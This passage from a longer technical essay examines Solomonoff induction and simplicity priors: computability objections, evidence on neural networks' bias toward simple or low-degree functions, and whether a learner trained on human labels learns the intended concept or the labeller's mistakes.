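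### Putnam's diagonal argument

No algorithm can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly. To approximate the prior of a string x, we can run all programs side by side and add each program's weight to a running total when it prints x. The total never falls, but we can't tell how close it is to its final value, because a program that hasn't printed x yet might still do so.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that rules out any computable replacement. He directed it against Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg restates it as a conflict between two requirements:

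1. On every sequence that some program can print, the predictor's probability for the correct next bit approaches 1.
2. An algorithm can compute the predictor's probabilities.

Suppose that a predictor meets both requirements. We can then build a sequence as Ebtekar and colleagues do, by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. This time a program can print the sequence, since an algorithm can compute the probabilities. But the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so it fails the first requirement.

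The circuit predictor is computable, so we can try this on the truth table, using AND, OR and NOT gates.

| Row | Output the predictor favours | Output we choose | Probability it gave our choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 37/98 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 17/37 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 5/17 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1/5 |

The chosen outputs form the function "bits equal", and the predictor is wrong about every row. It makes only four mistakes because the table has four rows, but on an endless sequence it would keep making them forever.

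Leonid Levin, the mathematician who made Solomonoff's proposal rigorous, used the weaker requirement that an algorithm can approximate the probabilities of whole strings from below, as the running total does. Some priors that meet this requirement are universal. But a predictor needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x), whose estimate can rise or fall as both totals grow.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no algorithm can approximate the predictions themselves from below. If one could, a program could use it to print 1s until the approximate probability of another 1 exceeded 1/2, which must happen eventually, since a program can print endless 1s. The program would then print a 0, go back to printing 1s, and repeat. The predictor would give a 1 a probability above 1/2 just before every 0, so it would never learn the pattern, even though a program can print the whole sequence.

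Defenders could say that Solomonoff's predictor strikes the best available balance between Putnam's requirements. Sterkenburg replies that one could equally call it unsatisfactory on both counts. If both are requirements, there is no universal method of prediction.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders have a standard reply to the dependence on the machine and another to the lack of computability. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that they can't use both. His argument goes as follows:

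1. Different universal machines give different priors, which can make different predictions.
2. Defenders reply that these differences disappear in the long run. Each prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. By a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, the predictions of two such priors almost surely converge as the data accumulate.
3. None of these priors is computable.
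4. Defenders reply that we can use a computable approximation, for example by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time.
5. Every computable prior gives a probability of zero to some computable sequence.
6. Two approximations may give zero probability to different sequences. The convergence theorem then doesn't apply to them, and they may disagree forever.
7. Anyone who relies on approximations therefore can't count on convergence, and anyone who relies on convergence needs priors that nobody can compute.

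Putnam's construction gives the sequence of probability zero. Each bit has probability at most 1/2, so the first n bits together have probability at most 2^(−n), which shrinks to zero as n grows.

Neth also gives an example of two computable priors that assign zero probability to different things. The first treats every bit as a fair coin toss, so it gives an endless run of 0s a probability of zero. The second gives that sequence a probability of 1. If only 0s ever appear, the first prior always gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2, and the second always gives it a probability of 1. Neither looks much like an approximation to Solomonoff's prior, but the same thing can happen with more sensible priors. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it also gives positive probability to the same evidence driving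 the two towards complete disagreement.

We could restore convergence by accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences. Neth objects that this would be a substantial assumption about the world, the kind Solomonoff's prior was supposed to make unnecessary. We could also reply that our real probabilities are the uncomputable ones, and that we use approximations only to report them. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but he thinks it plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear what having an uncomputable one would mean.

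The dilemma seems to me a serious problem for the claim that the prior is universal, but not for everyone who prefers short programs. It is no problem for someone who already accepts that every prior makes assumptions about the world, as Neth says of subjective Bayesians. Even perfect long-run convergence would not determine whether to predict 0 or 1 for the missing row.

### Computability does the work, not simplicity

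The guarantees for Solomonoff's predictor also depend on the assumption that the process behind the data is *effective*, meaning that an algorithm can compute its probabilities. Sterkenburg calls this an inductive assumption. It is very general but hard to assess, and he cites a statistician's joking remark that, as far as anyone knows, nature isn't limited to what statisticians can compute.

We could instead assume that the methods available to us are computable, and ask only for a predictor that does about as well as any of them. Averaging all computable predictors achieves this, but by Putnam's argument the average is not computable, so it isn't available to us under that assumption. If we allow uncomputable predictors, there is little reason, in Sterkenburg's view, to prefer Solomonoff's prior to this simpler average, which has the same kind of guarantee.

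A biased coin illustrates one reason why Sterkenburg doubts that the predictor owes its success to short programs. Suppose the coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten, and we feed its tosses to a universal machine. A program of twenty 1s then has a probability of about 12%, while the shorter program 000 has a probability of 0.1%. Another universal machine produces exactly the same prior from fair tosses, so its predictions are identical, but they look like a preference for short programs only when we describe them using the fair coin.

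Any predictor favours short descriptions in some language, because we can always give shorter codes to the outcomes it assigns higher probability. Giving XOR a probability of 4/5 favours simplicity in the language of XOR and AND gates, and giving OR a probability of 8/9 favours simplicity in the language of AND, OR and NOT. A preference for simplicity therefore rules out neither answer.

Solomonoff defended the predictor as a "gold standard" that nobody can run but that we can try to approximate, much as real reasoners might try to approximate an ideal of rationality. More computing power would bring us closer. Sterkenburg doubts that this tells us much about machine learning, because any computable method counts as an approximation for a suitable choice of machine and time limit. He also finds it weak as advice, because it leaves open which of the infinitely many versions to approximate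 and which approximations are better in the short run. Every computable approximation also loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. The advice then amounts to little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible.

A defender can avoid the complaint about emptiness by fixing an ordinary programming language and a time limit before looking at any learner. The claim that a learner approximates the resulting predictor then has content, but that content comes from the choice of language and time limit, and the universality theorems give no reason to prefer one choice over another.

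### Sequences on which the predictions never settle

Even the uncomputable predictor converges only with probability 1. If a fair coin generates the bits, the predictor's probabilities approach 1/2 except on a set of sequences with total probability zero. We might hope that this set contains only peculiar sequences, such as endless 0s, and no typical results of coin tossing. We can define a typical sequence precisely as one that is *Martin-Löf random*, which means that it passes every statistical test that an algorithm can carry out, such as whether 0 and 1 are equally common in the long run.

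Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, showed that this hope is false for some universal predictors. Saarinen (2025) explains their construction in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. We start with a universal prior M and use it to build a sequence bit by bit. The next bit is 0 if this keeps M's probability for the sequence so far no higher than the coin's, and 1 otherwise. Because M never gives the sequence a higher probability than the coin does, the sequence counts as random. We then mix M with another prior designed for this sequence, which assigns probability 1 to the next 0 whenever the next two bits are 01. The mixture is still universal, but it keeps assigning some of the 0s a probability well above 1/2.

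The predictor in this construction is designed to fail, and Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some other universal predictor converges on every random sequence. Saarinen reports that Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2015 that every universal mixture (a weighted average of all the priors that an algorithm can approximate from below) fails on some random sequence. In the version the thesis presents, the probabilities for 0 and 1 repeatedly add up to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount, so they can't both approach 1/2. The sum can fall short because some programs stop printing, and the prior leaves some probability for that.

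Saarinen shows that both kinds of failure also occur for computable sources other than the fair coin, including biased coins and sources whose probabilities change over time. The proofs require the probability of each next bit to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

It is unclear how much these failures matter. Neth notes that Bayesian convergence theorems in general hold only almost surely, so the problem is not specific to Solomonoff's prior. Saarinen suggests that the sequences are adversarial, since their construction depends on what the predictor does, and that the predictor may still suit tasks where nobody is trying to fool it. The bound on total log loss also holds, since it covers every sequence. The predictor can keep straying from the true probabilities on these random sequences, but its gains on some bits must offset its losses on others to within a constant.

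## Whether real data and trained networks favour short descriptions

The circuit predictor got 90% of the adder exercises wrong because XOR takes more gates than OR. If such cases are rare, and the functions behind real problems mostly have short descriptions, a predictor that favours short descriptions will also succeed in practice, and it will matter less which of the two standards we use. We can't prove mathematically whether real problems are like this, but researchers have looked for evidence by compressing real datasets and examining which functions neural networks compute before and after training.

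### How far real labels compress

Nobody can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset, but the length of any program that prints the dataset is an upper limit on it. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) first calculated this limit by compressing the data with an ordinary file compressor and adding the size of the decompression program. The total for a large set of Amazon reviews was 393.2 megabytes. It rose to 836.7 megabytes when the same data was randomly shuffled, so the compressor was exploiting structure in the data and not just a wasteful file format.

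Generalisation depends more on whether the labels are simple once the inputs are known. A classifier that assigns probabilities to labels can compress them, because a standard code spends about as many bits on each label as the classifier's log loss for it. Anyone with the inputs, the code and a copy of the classifier can recover every label. If Y stands for the labels, X for the inputs and p for the classifier, then

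K(Y | X) ≤ total log loss + K(p) + 2 · log₂ K(p) + c

where c is a small constant. For example, listing the labels of 50,000 images of ten kinds takes about 166,000 bits. A classifier that gives every correct label a probability of 1/2 cuts this to 50,000 bits, but we only save anything if we can describe the classifier in fewer than about 116,000.

Most networks, written out in full, are far longer than that. Goldblum and colleagues therefore trained only a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, which a fixed rule turned into all the weights, and then rounded those numbers coarsely. They tried this on two image datasets and a varied collection of tables, with the same number of examples in each class so that guessing the most common label would save no space. On most of the tables, the compressed labels and the network together took much less space than a plain list of the labels.

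They also gave the tables to a network designed for photographs, turning each row into an image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in such an image have nothing to do with each other, but the network still predicted well. A bound based on the length of its description accounted for most of its success:

risk ≤ training error + √( (K(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

This bound replaces the logarithm of the class's size in the finite-class bound with K(h) · ln 2. For a network that takes 10,000 bits to describe and a million examples, the square-root term is about six percentage points. The bound is proved for i.i.d. examples and a description language fixed in advance. The evidence that real networks compress far enough to make it useful is empirical.

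### What compression leaves open

These results rule out labels drawn uniformly at random, the case where all learners tie, but almost any regularity would do that. The results don't show that the target is the simplest function that fits the examples, or even close to it. If a description takes tens of thousands of bits, a great many other functions with descriptions of similar length may fit the same examples and give different outputs on new inputs.

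Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their upper limits are probably very loose, and that they can't be sure the pattern holds for all datasets. There is also a selection effect, since people mostly publish datasets in which they expect the inputs to predict the labels. The sample therefore leaves out problems that nobody thought worth posing. It may be the right sample for judging success in practice, but it provides little evidence about functions in general.

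A short description can also rely on the wrong feature. In the chest X-ray data, 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH had a pneumonia label. If we draw equally from both, encoding a label takes about 0.67 bits on average. Knowing the hospital reduces this to 0.51 bits without any information about the patient's lungs.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should be suspicious of simple solutions to hard problems. Vision took millions of years to evolve and has puzzled engineers for decades, so a trivial solution that seems to work, even on held-out data, most likely relies on superficial features. The paper accepts that favouring simplicity is generally sensible, but it proposes a prior *against* simple solutions for hard problems. It uses a small network to detect shortcuts, because whatever such a network can learn is probably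 too easy. This is compatible with the compression results, since the labels in a dataset may have a shorter description than the rule that would carry over to new settings, such as other hospitals.

### Simple sequences from language models

Goldblum and colleagues next tested whether language models give simple sequences a higher probability. They generated number sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i produces a sequence that begins 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity increased. Larger versions of the model gave simple sequences more probability than smaller versions did.

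GPT-3 was trained on a large amount of text, though, and could have learned this tendency from it, so the researchers also tested untrained versions of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights. They had the models generate strings of 0s and 1s and measured each string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. For strings of ten symbols, the untrained models produced simple ones exponentially more often than complex ones. The table shows the averages for 100,000 strings of 100 symbols from each source.

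| Source of the strings | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Fair coin | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, base size | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, large | 46.34 |

The difference between the coin and the untrained models is far too consistent to be chance, but it is only about 0.36 out of 98. Nearly all the simplicity in the bottom three rows came from training on text. The measure also detects only repetition, so it misses sequences like the digits of π, which have a short program but no repeating block. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models trained on human writing come to expect regularity, but much weaker evidence that the architecture favours short programs from the start. In the experiment with strings of a's and b's, likewise, only the trained transformer ever balanced the counts.

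### Networks on seven-bit truth tables

The best evidence for a bias before training comes from truth tables. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied functions of seven bits. Each function has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers randomly set the weights of a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The frequencies estimate a prior P(f), the probability that the network computes f before training.

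To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and applied a Lempel–Ziv measure. It looks for repeats in the string, as programs that make zip files do, and counts how often it finds something that isn't a copy of an earlier stretch. They report that other measures gave similar results. Simpler functions had much higher probabilities, roughly proportional to 2^(−K) for a function of complexity K.

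Earlier researchers had also found that networks prefer simple functions, but they couldn't change the strength of that preference, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalised. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution, which works in networks whose units have an S-shaped response. They compared standard deviations from 1 to 8 for the initial weights, trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fitted those perfectly, and tested them on the rest.

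On simple targets, the networks that started with a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer errors than those that started with 8. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit did no better than chance on any target, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorem.

The networks with a standard deviation of 8 were still strongly biased towards simple functions, and the simplest were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions, which is roughly 2^K at complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets a similar share of the prior. With a standard deviation of 1, the measured shares were nearly equal. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), a factor of 2^(0.1K) would remain, and functions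 of complexity 100 would together get about a thousand times the weight of the simplest. A slightly weaker bias can therefore make a network nearly always compute a complicated function.

The preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) also predicts what kind of function training will find. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For an error rate of 10% and 64 examples, this is about 0.1%. Multiplying this probability by the prior predicted well how complex the trained networks' functions would be, across several targets and numbers of examples. On two standard image datasets, error also rose as the initial weights became more spread out, though these problems were too large for the full prediction.

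All of these results come from experiments, not proofs, and the main experiments used strings of only 128 bits. For strings that short, the choice of description language can affect description length as much as the differences between functions do. Mingard and colleagues say that simplicity is probably one of many biases in neural networks, and that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 likely comes from other biases.

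### The missing row, given to a neural network

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) tested networks on a task very close to the missing-row example. Each input had 15 bits, and the target was the XOR of the first two. The networks trained on all 24,576 inputs in which those two bits were not both 1, then had to predict the target for the remaining 8,192.

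The researchers wrote the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1. If x and y are the first two bits in this notation, their XOR is simply the product xy. A transformer learned something very close to x + y − 1 instead:

| First two bits | XOR (xy) | OR | x + y − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 11 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

In the last row the network outputs −3, which neither function does. A negative number means 1, so if we look only at the sign, the network's output matches OR's. The network fitted the whole training set but was wrong on every unseen input.

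To explain this, Abbe and colleagues use the fact that any function of such bits is a sum of products of bits, each with a coefficient. The *degree* of the function is the number of bits in its largest product. XOR has degree 2, while x + y − 1 has degree 1. Of the functions that fit the training data, the *min-degree interpolator* is the one that puts the least weight on the largest products, then the least on the next largest, and so on.

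They proved that a *random features model*, a network whose first layer keeps its random weights while only the last layer learns, learns this function. With d inputs, a product of k bits appears in the random features with a squared strength of about d^(−k), so the network needs large output weights to use products of many bits. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest output weights that fit the training data, and therefore avoids those products. The proof assumes that the target depends on only a few bits and that the numbers of inputs and features grow without limit. A second proof covers some linear networks when one input bit stays constant during training. The result for transformers is only experimental.

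Other networks showed the bias less strongly. In this example, every solution that doesn't use the irrelevant bits has the form

(1 − α)(x + y − 1) + α · xy

where α says how much of the true XOR the network has kept. On the missing row this equals −3 + 4α. Setting α to 1/2 gives exactly OR, and the sign changes to the correct one only when α exceeds 3/4. A standard multilayer network learned a mixture of this kind.

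A few changes to the set-up weakened the bias further. In a related task, one of the two bits stayed constant during training, and the transformer could attend only backwards along the input and had no position labels. α was about 0.5 in two of the eight arrangements of the bits and at most 0.15 in the rest. When the target was the XOR of four bits with one of them held constant, a transformer with no other inputs almost recovered the full XOR, but adding a few irrelevant bits brought the low-degree solution back.

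*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) gives a short proof that the min-degree interpolator ignores bits that stay constant in training. If it used such a bit, replacing the bit with its constant value would give a function that fits the training data equally well with less weight on large products. A learner with this bias must therefore fail whenever the target depends on such a bit.

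### Where low degree and small circuits disagree

On the missing row, low degree and small circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates both favour OR. With three bits they can disagree. The rule "if a is 1, copy b, otherwise copy c" has a lower degree than b AND (a OR c) but needs a larger circuit.

| a, b, c | If a then b, otherwise c | b AND (a OR c) |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 |
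| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

They differ only on 001. Suppose the learner has seen the other seven rows. With the bits written as 0 and 1, the copying rule is c + ab − ac, which has degree 2, and the other function is ab + bc − abc, which has degree 3. (Writing the bits as +1 and −1 changes the coefficients but not the degrees.) No other function of degree 2 or less fits the seven rows, so a learner that minimises degree answers 1 on 001.

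The smallest circuit for the copying rule, (a AND b) OR (NOT a AND c), has four gates, while the rival needs only two. With a weight of 2^(−gates), the circuit predictor gives the answer 0 a probability of 4/5, so it disagrees with the other learner even though both favour simplicity.

The conflict is sharper for the XOR of many bits, also called *parity*. The XOR of 40 bits takes 156 AND, OR and NOT gates, which is very few for a function of that many bits, but it has the highest possible degree. Abbe and colleagues consider a learner that has to learn the XOR of k bits but sees only inputs with at most r ones. They prove that the mean squared error of the min-degree interpolator is larger than the square of the binomial coefficient C(k − 1, r). For 15 bits and at most six ones, that is over nine million. Always answering 0, halfway between the two possible outputs, would give an error of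 1.

Abbe and colleagues regard a preference for low degree as a form of Occam's razor, but they suspect that a preference for short descriptions would often suit reasoning tasks better. If so, these networks' bias toward low degree is a defect, which they suggest correcting by changing the architecture or penalising long descriptions during training.

### Programs that are short for a transformer

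Inputs longer than any in the training data are a common example of an unseen region. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024), which extends the study of low-degree solutions beyond Boolean functions, points out that training inputs have some maximum length no matter how densely we sample them.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposes that transformers cope with inputs longer than those seen in training when the task has a short program in RASP-L, a language that allows only operations a transformer can easily carry out and learn. RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it restricts arithmetic on positions. Parity takes one line in most languages but has no simple program in RASP-L. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on short inputs and tested them on longer ones.

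| Task | Simple RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | Almost perfect up to twice the training length |
| Copying symbols that are all different | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Copying a sequence of only two symbols | No | Failure |
| Addition | No | No better than chance at five or more symbols beyond training |
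| Parity | No | No better than chance at five or more symbols beyond training |

The researchers also changed the tasks, which helps rule out other explanations for the pattern of successes and failures. Addition has a much shorter RASP-L program if the network writes the answer starting from the last digit, since each carry then depends on what it has just written. With this change, and with markers showing each digit's position, most networks trained on more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when the carries ran the whole length. With the digits in the usual order, none of them managed such long carries. Writing out intermediate steps helped with parity but hurt with finding the most frequent symbol, a task where the steps have no short program.

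These measurements cover a handful of tasks, and the general rule is still a conjecture. The language was also designed around what transformers learn easily, which makes its success less surprising. If the rule is right, transformers do favour short descriptions, but in a language where parity is complicated.

The researchers also report that a transformer trained on AND did not learn the min-degree interpolator, and they conjecture that it learned the shortest RASP-L program instead. Abbe and colleagues reply that every input bit mattered in that experiment. They consider it a boundary case, because the low-degree bias returned in their own tests once there were enough irrelevant bits.

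### Does parameter volume act like a preference for simplicity?

In the discussion that produced the three proposals, Lucius Bushnaq gave a general reason to expect networks to favour simple functions. A network with ten parameters might compute one function whenever three of them each lie within a particular tenth of their range, whatever the other seven are, and another function only when six of them do. The first function fills a thousandth of the space of parameter settings and the second fills a millionth, so a learner that starts with equal weight on all settings favours the first by a thousand to one. His prior over programs of a fixed length favours short programs in the same way.

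Bushnaq has since proved a bound of this kind for Bayesian learning, which reweights all the parameter settings as examples come in. Take any setting w\* and a tolerance ε. Let V be the share of the parameter space whose log-probabilities stay within ε of those of w\* on all possible inputs. Over N examples,

total expected log loss ≤ −log₂ V + N · ε + expected log loss of w\*

In the example with ten parameters, −log₂ V is about 10 bits for one function and 20 for the other. Like his bound for programs, this one holds however the inputs are drawn.

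However, the bound doesn't imply that functions with short programs fill a large volume. Bushnaq splits this question into two conjectures. The first is that a predictor based on programs does almost as well as any such network, apart from the extra loss from having to describe the network's architecture. He guesses that something like this is true. The second is the converse, that the network does almost as well as the predictor based on programs, and he expects this to be false for arbitrary architectures. For example, a family of polynomials counts as a network under his definition, and there is little reason to expect its parameter volumes to match program lengths.

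He had hoped to prove the converse for networks that can imitate a general-purpose computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps, but the unused parameters were an obstacle. A computer ignores whatever follows the end of a program, but a network's unused parameters can disturb the calculation unless something blocks them. His attempts kept multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than 1, when he wanted to add only a fixed number of bits. With a factor of 2, a 500-bit program would need 1,000 bits, and its weight would fall from 2^(−500) to 2^(−1000). The measurements by Mingard and colleagues support the link between simplicity and volume for seven-bit functions, but they do not settle the general conjecture.

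Kaarel objects that real training differs from Bayesian learning. Gradient descent starts at one setting and moves in small steps, so it can miss a large region of good settings if no downhill path leads there. The wheel is a simple idea that people can think up, but evolution, which also works by small changes, has not readily produced it. Bushnaq agrees in the chat that what training can find matters a great deal, and describes his account as a simplified first approximation.

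There is some evidence that the approximation is good. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work by members of their group that compared trained networks with networks drawn at random from those that fit the data. For many datasets and architectures, training and random sampling produced a given function with roughly the same probability. Goldblum and colleagues also mention experiments in which networks generalised well without any gradient-based training, which suggests that the architecture accounts for much of their ability to generalise.

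Parity is the main counterexample. If the target is the XOR of some subset of 40 bits, about fifty examples are enough to identify the subset, and simple linear algebra can find it from them. But gradient descent gets almost no guidance, because a subset that is wrong by a single bit does no better than any other wrong one.

An experiment by Abbe and colleagues shows how training differs from Bayesian learning. A multilayer network failed to learn the XOR of 30 bits, even from 100,000 examples. The same network succeeded when it trained first on the examples with few ones and the rest were added gradually. A Bayesian learner would have reached the same posterior either way, since the order of the examples doesn't affect it. So for this target, the volume of the solution can't determine whether training finds it.

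Kaarel's other objection concerns very wide networks, and it applies even to Bayesian learning. Abbe and colleagues treat random features models as approximations to wide networks in which training barely changes the features. Their results imply that, with 100 inputs, raising the function's degree by one multiplies the squared size of the output weights the network needs by about 100. Such a network favours low degree whether or not the function has a small circuit, so Kaarel has good reason to expect it to behave unlike the circuit predictor. It may still do well in practice, since mathematical models of infinitely wide networks also reach low error on standard image datasets, as Mingard and colleagues point out.

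## Whether the target is the labeller's answer or the concept meant

Every standard so far assumes that an unseen input has a correct output. When people supply the outputs, the correct one could be either the answer the labeller would give or the answer that fits the concept meant.

Suppose the person who fills in the alarm tables means the alarm to ring whenever at least one sensor goes off, but habitually treats two signals at once as an electrical fault and writes 0. The rows 00, 01 and 10 are still labelled 0, 1 and 1. The correct answer for the input 11 is 1 if the target is what the person means, but 0 if the target is what the person will write.

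Suppose a labeller marks each photograph in a large collection "dog" or "not dog", and half of the photographs show dogs. The labeller gets 2% of the photographs wrong, and the mistakes are systematic, so anyone who knew the labeller's habits could predict them. "Is this a dog?" and "Would the labeller call this a dog?" then have different answers for those photographs.

An ordinary test can rank a learner that copies the labeller's mistakes above one that has learned what a dog is. If the same person labels 10,000 test photographs, the first learner gets a perfect score and the second has about 200 correct answers marked wrong. A network that perfectly matched Mount Sinai's chest X-ray labels would likewise have learned to predict when radiologists mention pneumonia, rather than when patients have it.

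Sometimes the labeller's answer is the one we want. A search engine that predicts which pictures a customer hopes to find under "dog" should take into account how that customer uses the word, while a vet's filing system should not. The customer can confirm whether the search engine's prediction was right, but it is less clear what makes an answer right for the vet.

### Why an ideal predictor copies the mistakes

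In a note from a collection dated 2023 to 2026, Kaarel writes that people can learn a word from someone without picking up that person's mistakes, whereas Solomonoff's predictor would, roughly speaking, make the same mistakes as its teacher. Kaarel sees this problem in many proposals for aligning AI with what people want, including nearly all those that rely on human feedback.

To see why the predictor copies its teacher, let a hypothesis be a program that takes a photograph and returns a probability for each label. Its cost is the length of the program plus its total log loss, and its posterior weight is proportional to 2^(−cost). Suppose that the concept of a dog takes 1,000 bits to describe, and that describing the labeller's mistakes takes 3,000 more. A program that knows only the concept can treat the mistakes as random noise with a rate of 2%. Its expected loss per label is then

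−0.02 · log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 · log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.1414 bits

For 100,000 labels, and ignoring the few bits needed to state the noise rate, the costs are as follows.

| Hypothesis | Program length in bits | Log loss in bits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for every photograph | about 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| The concept, with 2% noise | 1,000 | 14,144 | 15,144 |
| The concept and the mistakes | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

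The third hypothesis beats the second by 11,144 bits, or odds of 2^11,144 to 1, so the predictor is practically certain to call a wolf a dog if the labeller would.

More labels from the same labeller make the predictor worse at recognising dogs. At 10,000 labels, the noisy concept takes only 2,414 bits, while the program with the mistakes takes 4,000. Above about 21,000 labels, the program with the mistakes takes fewer bits, because knowing the mistakes in advance saves more bits of loss than describing them takes.

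This follows from the guarantee that made the predictor attractive. Sterkenburg's bound on total loss covers every hypothesis, including the labeller's habits, so the predictor can't keep losing 0.14 bits per label forever. Lattimore and Hutter's algorithm A\* is even less able to avoid learning those habits, because it must fit every training label and can't treat any as noise. Their theorem therefore limits how often A\* disagrees with the labeller, but doesn't limit how often it is wrong about dogs.

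### Charging more for length

One remedy that Kaarel considers is a stronger preference for simplicity than Solomonoff's. Multiply the program's length by a weight λ before adding the log loss. The three hypotheses now cost 100,000, 1,000λ + 14,144 and 4,000λ. The noisy concept is cheaper than the program with the mistakes if

3,000λ > 14,144, or λ > 4.7

and cheaper than the coin if

1,000λ < 85,856, or λ < 86

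Any weight between these limits selects the concept. With n labels, a noise loss of H bits per label, a concept of A bits and mistakes of B bits, the limits are

n · H / B < λ < n · (1 − H) / A

Both grow in proportion to n. For a million labels they are about 47 and 859, so no single weight works for every amount of data. With a weight of 10, the learner selects the concept when it has between about 11,600 and 212,000 labels. With more labels than that, the mistakes are worth learning again. Kaarel accepts that the prior has to get stronger as the dataset grows. This is odd, because a prior is supposed to express what the learner believed before it saw the data.

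We can also read λ as the minimum number of bits of loss that each bit of program must save. The concept saves 85,856 bits of loss for 1,000 bits of program, or 86 per bit, while encoding the mistakes saves fewer than 5 per bit. The method works here because the mistakes save so little per bit, and it fails when the labeller's mistakes are easy to describe. Suppose that the whole 2% comes from calling wolves dogs, which takes only 100 bits to add to the program. This addition saves 141 bits of loss per bit, more than the concept itself does. The method then selects the concept with the wolves included up to a weight of about 91, and the coin beyond that, so no weight selects the concept alone.

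A large λ can also favour a cruder concept. If a 200-bit rule such as "furry, with four legs" agrees with 90% of the labels, its loss is about 46,900 bits, and it becomes the preferred hypothesis once λ exceeds 41.

Kaarel mentions two variants. One is to fix a limit on program length, which in the example could be anywhere from 1,000 bits to just under 4,000, though a badly chosen limit gives nonsense. The other is to plot the lowest achievable loss against program length and look for where the curve flattens. Here that happens at 1,000 bits, but someone who didn't know the length of the concept would have to judge which bend in the curve mattered.

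### A universal predictor as the hypothesis

A reader of the note objected that a steeper length penalty need not change anything, because one of the hypotheses can itself be a universal predictor that penalises length at the ordinary rate.

Suppose that the photographs and labels form one long sequence, so that a hypothesis can look back at earlier labels. Let a universal predictor take 500 bits to write down (an invented figure), and count only its loss on the labels. It knows nothing about dogs at the start. As the labels come in it learns the concept and then the mistakes, at a total loss of at most about 4,000 bits. With a weight of 10, the costs are

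- the concept, with 2% noise: 10 × 1,000 + 14,144 = 24,144
- the concept and the mistakes: 10 × 4,000 = 40,000
- the universal predictor: 10 × 500 + 4,000 = 9,000

The extra weight applies only to the length of the initial program. Log loss, which gets no extra weight, accounts for what the predictor learns later. No weight helps in this example, because the universal predictor has both the shorter program and the lower loss. A large enough weight could exclude it if its program were longer than the concept's description, but a full description of what dogs look like is probably much longer than a universal predictor.

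Kaarel agrees about sequences but hopes that functions are different. In the function case, the program receives one photograph at a time and never sees the other labels. It could still imitate a universal predictor by picking another program at random and running it. If all the photographs share one random string, the same randomly chosen program labels them all. The earlier labels are then evidence about which program it is, so the hypothesis again amounts to a universal predictor. Kaarel proposes giving each photograph its own random bits. The program then picks a new program each time, so the earlier labels carry no information about the next one.

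For the missing row, this would lower the circuit predictor's probability of 1 from 8/9 to 61/98, or 62%, whatever the other rows contain.

This answer rules out the particular trick in the objection, but it doesn't prove that no other hypothesis could bring the mistakes back with only a small penalty. Kaarel acknowledges this, calling the example somewhat cherry-picked and the steeper penalty very unlikely to come close to a full solution.

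### Small black dogs and black rocks

A learner can miss the concept even when every label is right. In *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, Armstrong imagines someone who has seen no dogs except small black ones, and nothing else that is small and black. The rule "dogs are the small black things" then separates dogs from everything else in that person's surroundings. Elsewhere, the same rule counts small black rocks as dogs and leaves out white poodles.

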